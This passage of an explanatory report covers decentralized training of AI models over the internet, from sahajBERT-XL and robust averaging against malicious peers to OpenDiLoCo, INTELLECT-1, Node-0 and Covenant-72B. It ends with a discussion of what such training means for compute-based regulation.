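sahajBERT-XL has 72.5 million parameters, about four times as many as the first model. Diskin and colleagues estimated that training it would take more than three months on eight V100s, even with a head start from the existing model. For this they used Net2Net, a method that copies a trained network's parameters into a larger one. They started from sahajBERT as it was after 10,000 updates.

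The new model also represented word positions differently and used a different activation function, so some of its parameters had no direct counterpart in the old model. The researchers filled in the activation function's new parameters with copies of existing ones plus a little random noise. They then ran 500 steps with a learning rate of zero so that the optimizer could accumulate gradient statistics without changing the model. They also raised the target batch size from 4,096 to 16,384.

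Fourteen volunteers finished the training in 22 days with free cloud GPUs and TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. To save time and memory, the GPUs did part of their work in a 16-bit number format called float16. The TPUs used bfloat16, another 16-bit format that is less precise but can represent much larger and smaller numbers. When a run mixed the two formats, the model consistently diverged, meaning it got worse instead of better, whether training started from sahajBERT or from scratch.

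The researchers solved the problem by switching the TPUs to 32-bit numbers and leaving the GPUs on float16. The TPUs lost the speed advantage of 16-bit arithmetic, but a peer with eight TPU cores was still faster than any single-GPU peer.

sahajBERT-XL scored higher than the first model on both tasks, but its lead over XLM-R Large on names was only 0.11 points. The researchers could afford to train it only once and did not test the design changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from its size. In September 2021, Ryabinin told BigDATAwire that DeDLOC's limit was probably about a billion parameters.

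### Checking who takes part

Anyone could connect to an open run and send anything, so sahajBERT's organizers admitted only volunteers whose usernames were on an allowlist. A central server checked each volunteer's identity through Hugging Face and looked up the username on the list. It then sent the volunteer the address of a peer already in the run and an access token containing the volunteer's username, public key and an expiry date. The server signed the token so that nobody could alter or forge it.

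Only the holder of a private key can sign a message with it, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. When one peer, Alice, contacted another, Bob, she sent her token, Bob's public key, the current time and a random number that she used only once, and signed the whole message. Bob rejected it if the token was invalid or had expired, the signature did not match, the message was too old or meant for someone else, or he had recently seen the same random number. Alice made similar checks on his reply.

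These checks keep out people not on the list. They also stop an outsider from posing as a volunteer, changing a message in transit, or recording a message and sending it again. But they make an otherwise decentralized run depend on a central server for admission.

But a signature only proves who sent a gradient, not that the sender calculated it correctly. An approved volunteer could still send false numbers on purpose, and a faulty GPU could do so by accident. If 15 of 16 peers send the same gradient *g* and the last sends −1,000*g*, the plain average is about −62*g*, and the next update moves the model far in the wrong direction. Organizers can remove the culprit from the list only after they notice the problem and find out who caused it.

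### Averaging that tolerates bad gradients

In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for training with untrusted peers. Three of the four authors had also worked on DeDLOC. The method assumes that fewer than half of the peers are malicious and that all peers have access to the same training data.

It begins by replacing the plain average with one that limits the influence of outliers. The result *x* of averaging the gradients *g*ᵢ has to satisfy

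Σᵢ (*g*ᵢ − *x*) × min(1, τ / ‖*g*ᵢ − *x*‖) = 0

where ‖*g*ᵢ − *x*‖ is the distance between a peer's gradient and the result. A gradient within the distance τ counts in full, and one farther away pulls on the result only as strongly as if it were at that distance. Suppose four peers send the number 1 and a fifth sends −1,000. Their plain average is −199.2. With τ set to 1, the clipped average is 0.75, because the four honest peers each pull upwards by 0.25 and the fifth can pull downwards by only 1.

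An attacker could still do damage by shifting the average slightly at every step. To catch this, a public random seed determines which examples each peer must process, so any other peer can repeat the calculation. Before averaging, all peers publish a hash of their gradients, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. After each step, the group picks a few validators at random, so attackers cannot predict when one will check them. Each validator recalculates another peer's gradients instead of computing new ones, and reports any mismatch. Everyone then repeats the disputed calculation, and the group bans whichever peer was wrong, the accused or the accuser.

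A peer could also cheat when it averages its part of the gradient. To catch this, the other peers wait until it has published a hash of its result and then draw a random direction. Each peer computes how far its own term in the equation above points in that direction and publishes this one number. If the average is correct, these numbers add up to zero. Checking the equation directly would require the peers to exchange all their gradients again, while the extra traffic from this test grows with the square of the number of peers but not with the size of the model.

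One person could also join under hundreds of names and outvote the honest peers. Gorbunov and colleagues would require each new peer to compute correct gradients for many steps before its work counts. An attacker's influence would then depend on computing power rather than the number of accounts. They describe this rule as a heuristic, and their proofs of convergence cover only a group of peers that can shrink but not grow.

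The test used 16 peers, seven of them malicious, to train a small image classifier. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together, for example by sending their gradients reversed and multiplied by 1,000. The group usually banned them all within 150 steps. With strong clipping and two validators per step, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered from every type of attack. One validator was enough for every type except the one in which the attackers kept their gradients within the normal spread of the honest ones. Without any attack, strong clipping lowered the final accuracy by 0.6%.

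The second test used ALBERT-large, the same design as sahajBERT, again with seven attackers among 16 machines. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have needed to reach the same point from scratch. The test left out the attack that had required two validators, because it was hard to carry out efficiently across separate machines. All the attackers were simulated, and the sahajBERT run relied on its allowlist instead. Hardware as varied as sahajBERT's would also make the hash comparison harder, because different types of GPU can round the same calculation slightly differently, and any difference changes the hash.

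## Larger models: the NeurIPS 2021 text-to-image run and later runs built on hivemind

For the NeurIPS conference in December 2021, Ryabinin and seven colleagues from Yandex, Hugging Face and the University of Washington set up a training run for a model of nominally about a billion parameters, the size Ryabinin had said was probably DeDLOC's limit. *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin et al., 2022) describes the run as a demonstration in which viewers could take part. A web page explained the method, and visitors could join with their own GPU or a free cloud GPU.

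### From caption to picture

The model follows the design of DALL-E, OpenAI's text-to-image model, which treats an image as a sequence of symbols, much as a language model treats text. A separate pretrained network, VQGAN, turns each 8-by-8-pixel block of an image into one of 8,192 possible codes, so a 256-by-256-pixel image becomes a grid of 1,024 codes. The transformer, which the volunteers trained, learns to predict these codes one at a time from the caption and the codes before them. VQGAN then turns the predicted codes back into pixels.

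The organizers took the first 100 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and skipped about 10% because of short captions, extreme proportions, or sexual or other unsuitable content. They converted the remaining images to codes in advance and compressed them, so streaming the data took about 18 times less bandwidth than streaming the original images.

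### A gradient small enough to send

The transformer has 64 layers. If each layer had its own parameters, the model would have about 1.1 billion of them, and a 32-bit gradient would take up 4.4 GB.

Borzunov and colleagues reduced this with weight sharing. The layers differ in which earlier image codes they can use, such as those in the same row or column. They repeat in groups of four (row, column, row, row), except for the last layer, which uses nearby codes. All the groups share one set of parameters. The table that turns input symbols into lists of numbers also turns the model's output back into symbols. This leaves about an eighth of the parameters, or roughly 140 million, but the GPU still computes all 64 layers.

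The peers also sent most gradient values in 8 bits. They used 16 bits for arrays with fewer than 65,536 values, which add little to the traffic. Treating all values as 8-bit, the savings on a 50-megabit connection are:

| Gradient | Size | Time to send once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters, 32 bits | 4.4 GB | 11.7 minutes |
| With weight sharing, 32 bits | 550 MB | 88 seconds |
| With weight sharing, 8 bits | 138 MB | 22 seconds |

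In all-reduce, each peer sends nearly twice the gradient's size in data, so a round takes about 44 seconds with the smaller gradient, instead of more than 23 minutes with the larger one. The run made roughly 25,000 updates in two and a half months, an average of one every 4.4 minutes, which is easily enough time for the shorter rounds. Sending the larger gradient for that many updates would alone have taken more than a year.

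The organizers also used batches eight times larger than usual, so the peers averaged gradients only an eighth as often for the same number of examples. Large batches can make training unstable, and the LAMB optimizer counters this by scaling each layer's update to the size of its parameters. Combined with the 32-fold smaller gradient, the larger batches cut traffic per example by a factor of about 256. Borzunov and colleagues put typical internet connections at a thousandth as fast as a cluster's network, so the reduction in traffic made up for much of the difference. The peers hid some of the remaining delay by computing while they communicated.

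### Fitting the model into a small GPU

The organizers wanted the model to run on GPUs with 8 to 12 GB of memory. LAMB stores two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take 8 bytes per parameter, or 8.8 GB for 1.1 billion parameters. Weight sharing reduces this to 1.1 GB, and an 8-bit version of LAMB reduces it further to about 275 MB. The peers kept these averages in main memory instead of on the GPU. At each update they copied the gradient to main memory, calculated the new parameters there and copied them back to the GPU.

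Weight sharing does not reduce the memory needed for the layers' intermediate results, which a GPU normally keeps until it has worked backwards through the network. For this, the model uses reversible layers. Each layer splits its input into two halves, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and computes

*y*₁ = *x*₁ + *F*(*x*₂)  and  *y*₂ = *x*₂ + *G*(*y*₁)

where *F* and *G* are the layer's two main operations. On the way back, the GPU can recover the input from the output:

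*x*₂ = *y*₂ − *G*(*y*₁)  and  *x*₁ = *y*₁ − *F*(*x*₂)

It can therefore discard each layer's input and recalculate it later, at the price of running *F* and *G* again.

Taking part still required a lot of memory and bandwidth. One participant measured 13 GB of RAM in use, and 50 GB of uploads and 50 GB of downloads in six hours. The combined traffic was about 17 GB an hour, well over twice that of an average volunteer device in the sahajBERT run.

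### The outcome

The run lasted two and a half months and completed about 80% of the planned 31,250 steps. The planned schedule raised the learning rate during the first tenth of training and then lowered it steadily. If the schedule ended at zero, the rate was still about 22% of its peak when the run stopped. The model therefore missed the final small updates, which usually improve a model further.

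Besides the authors, 37 volunteers each contributed for at least ten minutes. That threshold is so low that the count gives little indication of how much of the computing power came from the public.

Borzunov and colleagues show images for nine prompts, which they took from the training journal of another text-to-image project. They divide the prompts into three groups:

- For three prompts, the images look realistic.
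- For another three, the objects have the wrong shapes, although the style, textures and colors suit the prompt.
- The last three prompts combine ideas that did not appear together in the training images, and the model could still draw them. The researchers checked this by looking through the training images closest to each prompt.

For each prompt, the model generated 128 images, and CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, picked the best four. Restricting the model to its most likely codes at each step also greatly improved the images.

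The run has no quality score and no comparison with the same model trained on an ordinary cluster, so the evidence is much weaker than for sahajBERT, which the researchers tested against three other models. Borzunov and colleagues attribute the wrong shapes to the model being too small to capture the full variety of LAION-400M. Weight sharing may have contributed, because it left the model with only about 140 million separate parameters. Testing this would require training a version without sharing, whose gradient would be eight times larger. The run does show that a changing group of peers could sustain ten weeks of training for a model that needs as much computation as one with a billion separate parameters.

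### OpenDiLoCo: averaging about once an hour

Peers can also save bandwidth by averaging less often, which lets every layer keep its own parameters. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, does this with two optimizers. Each peer starts from the shared parameters θ and makes *H* updates on its own data with an ordinary inner optimizer, ending at its own parameters θᵢ. The *n* peers then average how far they have moved:

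Δ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

An outer optimizer uses Δ in place of a gradient to update the shared parameters. Its momentum carries each update partly in the direction of earlier rounds. With *H* set to 500, the peers average once every 500 local updates.

Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, built an open version of DiLoCo on hivemind for their company, Prime Intellect. They used hivemind's distributed hash table to coordinate the peers and its all-reduce to average the peers' changes to the model. Another version used the standard communication software for Nvidia GPUs, but that software could not connect machines behind home-style routers.

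They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters at four sites, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each site had a server with eight powerful data-center GPUs (H100s), and the connections between sites ranged from 127 to 935 megabits per second. The servers worked alone for about 67.5 minutes at a time and then averaged for five minutes, so averaging took 6.9% of the training time. Averaging for five minutes after every update would have taken about 97%.

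The cost shows up in the quality of the model. In a separate experiment with the same model size, Jaghouar and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better:

| Training method | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| One worker | 11.85 |
| Four workers' computing power, averaging at every step | 10.52 |
| Four workers, averaging every 125 steps | 10.76 |
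| Four workers, averaging every 500 steps | 11.14 |

Quadrupling the computing power lowered perplexity by 1.33 with ordinary data-parallel training. Averaging every 125 steps kept 82% of that gain but would have taken about 23% of the time at the four sites. Averaging every 500 steps kept only 53%. In a longer run with a smaller 150-million-parameter model, eight workers that averaged every 500 steps almost matched data-parallel training, with a perplexity of 13.73 against 13.68. The loss in quality therefore depends on the length and setup of the run as well as on how often the peers average.

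Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-1, kept DiLoCo but not hivemind. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 42 days, using up to 14 servers at a time. The company's announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, introduced a new framework, Prime, and reported up to 40 times better use of bandwidth between similar data centers than the OpenDiLoCo release. The servers communicated through a virtual private network because the averaging software needed private addresses. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) found that this network became a bottleneck, especially between continents, and concluded that a library working over public addresses, as hivemind does, would have made training faster. Ryabinin, by then at Together AI, co-wrote the report.

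### Node-0: splitting the model across GPUs

With DiLoCo, each site still needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis, another company working on training over the internet, removed that requirement in its 2025 run, Node-0, by dividing a model with 7.5 billion parameters into stages of consecutive layers. Each GPU held one stage, and several GPUs held copies of the same stage. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the run used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs from 303 active participants, many with connections below 100 megabits per second.

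Splitting the model adds traffic, because each stage has to send its results to the next. In Snewin's example, the results for one text of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 MB, which takes about five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. Passing them through 32 layers on separate machines would take almost three minutes. Pluralis restricted the layers' outputs to a small set of directions shared by all the stages, so a GPU sends only the position along each direction. This made the messages about 100 times smaller.

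Pluralis built its software on hivemind and kept the distributed hash table, the communication functions and the basic averaging system. It also used the Learning@home code for hosting parts of a model on different machines. Snewin writes that the company could not have built its library without hivemind. Three parts caused trouble at this scale:

- **Group averaging.** Moshpit averaging needed several rounds and worked best with 50 to 100 peers, more than a stage usually had. Pluralis replaced it with a single round that carries on with whoever is left when a peer fails.
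- **Compression errors.** PowerSGD remembers what it left out of one gradient and adds it to the next. In hivemind's version, a peer updated this record even when averaging failed. Pluralis added a backup copy that changes only after the whole exchange succeeds.
- **The single hash table.** With every peer in every stage using the same table, it became a bottleneck, so Pluralis gave each stage its own.

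Failures were common, and some peers averaged with only a tenth of the others, so copies of the same stage drifted apart. Every five updates, the peers averaged a small subset of their parameters directly to bring the copies closer together.

In just over three weeks, the model trained on 36 billion tokens, and its loss stayed close to that of a run on ordinary infrastructure. But the run covered only about five tokens per parameter, compared with 100 for INTELLECT-1, so it does not show how the method would perform over full-length training. Pluralis has since moved to a system called Agora. *What is Agora?*, published by the company, lists a September 2026 test run, Pluralis-13B, with 62.4 billion tokens.

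RL Swarm, a project from the company Gensyn, uses hivemind to send messages between models. Each participant trains a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems. The models answer a question, comment on each other's answers and vote on the best one. Gensyn reports faster learning, but this is not evidence about hivemind's gradient averaging because the participants do not train one shared model.

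### Distance from the largest models

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest models trained over the internet had used about one-thousandth as many arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training as the largest models of the time. This total had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

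Epoch AI doubts that it will happen this decade, mainly because gathering enough computers is difficult. Training for 100 days at Folding@home's peak speed would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4 but far below the largest models of 2025. A network as well funded as Bitcoin could train at the scale of those models. Epoch AI considers bandwidth a smaller obstacle because developers can still combine many of the known ways to save it.

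A larger run was already under way when Epoch AI published these estimates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports the result, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. The run did not use hivemind; participants exchanged their updates through cloud storage. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced the data from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, after 20 minutes of computing.

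On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data center. LLaMA-2-70B did better on five of the other six tests. Anyone could join the run without approval, but each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are among the most powerful GPUs available. That requirement put the run out of reach of ordinary volunteers.

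Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, based on a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run in its summary, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around 1,000 times more. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1, whose report came out 15 months earlier. This growth is slower than the 20-fold annual trend, but two runs are too few to show a slowdown.

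### What this means for regulation

Many proposals for regulating AI identify the models that need oversight by the computing power used to train them. This works best when training requires a large data center, which is hard to hide and has an owner whom a government can order to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that training over the internet weakens both advantages. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies, none of which would see its full size. Infrequent averaging also leaves less network traffic to detect. INTELLECT-1's servers communicated only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the interval to hide the pattern. In a network without a central coordinator, there may be nobody who can shut the run down.

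The sahajBERT organizers controlled a server that admitted volunteers, and Node-0 had a similar component, so the authorities would have known whom to approach. But the organizers chose to have this control, and others can use open-source software such as hivemind without it.

Kryś and colleagues also point out that these methods do not reduce the total computing power a model needs. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. They see possible benefits too, such as less concentration of power and training on private data that never leaves its owner's machines.

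*The Closing Window* (2026) discusses responses such as limiting the memory of computer clusters that governments do not monitor. This would restrict data-parallel training more than a design like Node-0, where each GPU holds only one stage of the model. The paper also discusses lowering the size threshold for monitoring, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, and using intelligence agencies to find hidden runs. A lower threshold would make monitoring more intrusive, and skilled developers might be able to disguise their traffic.
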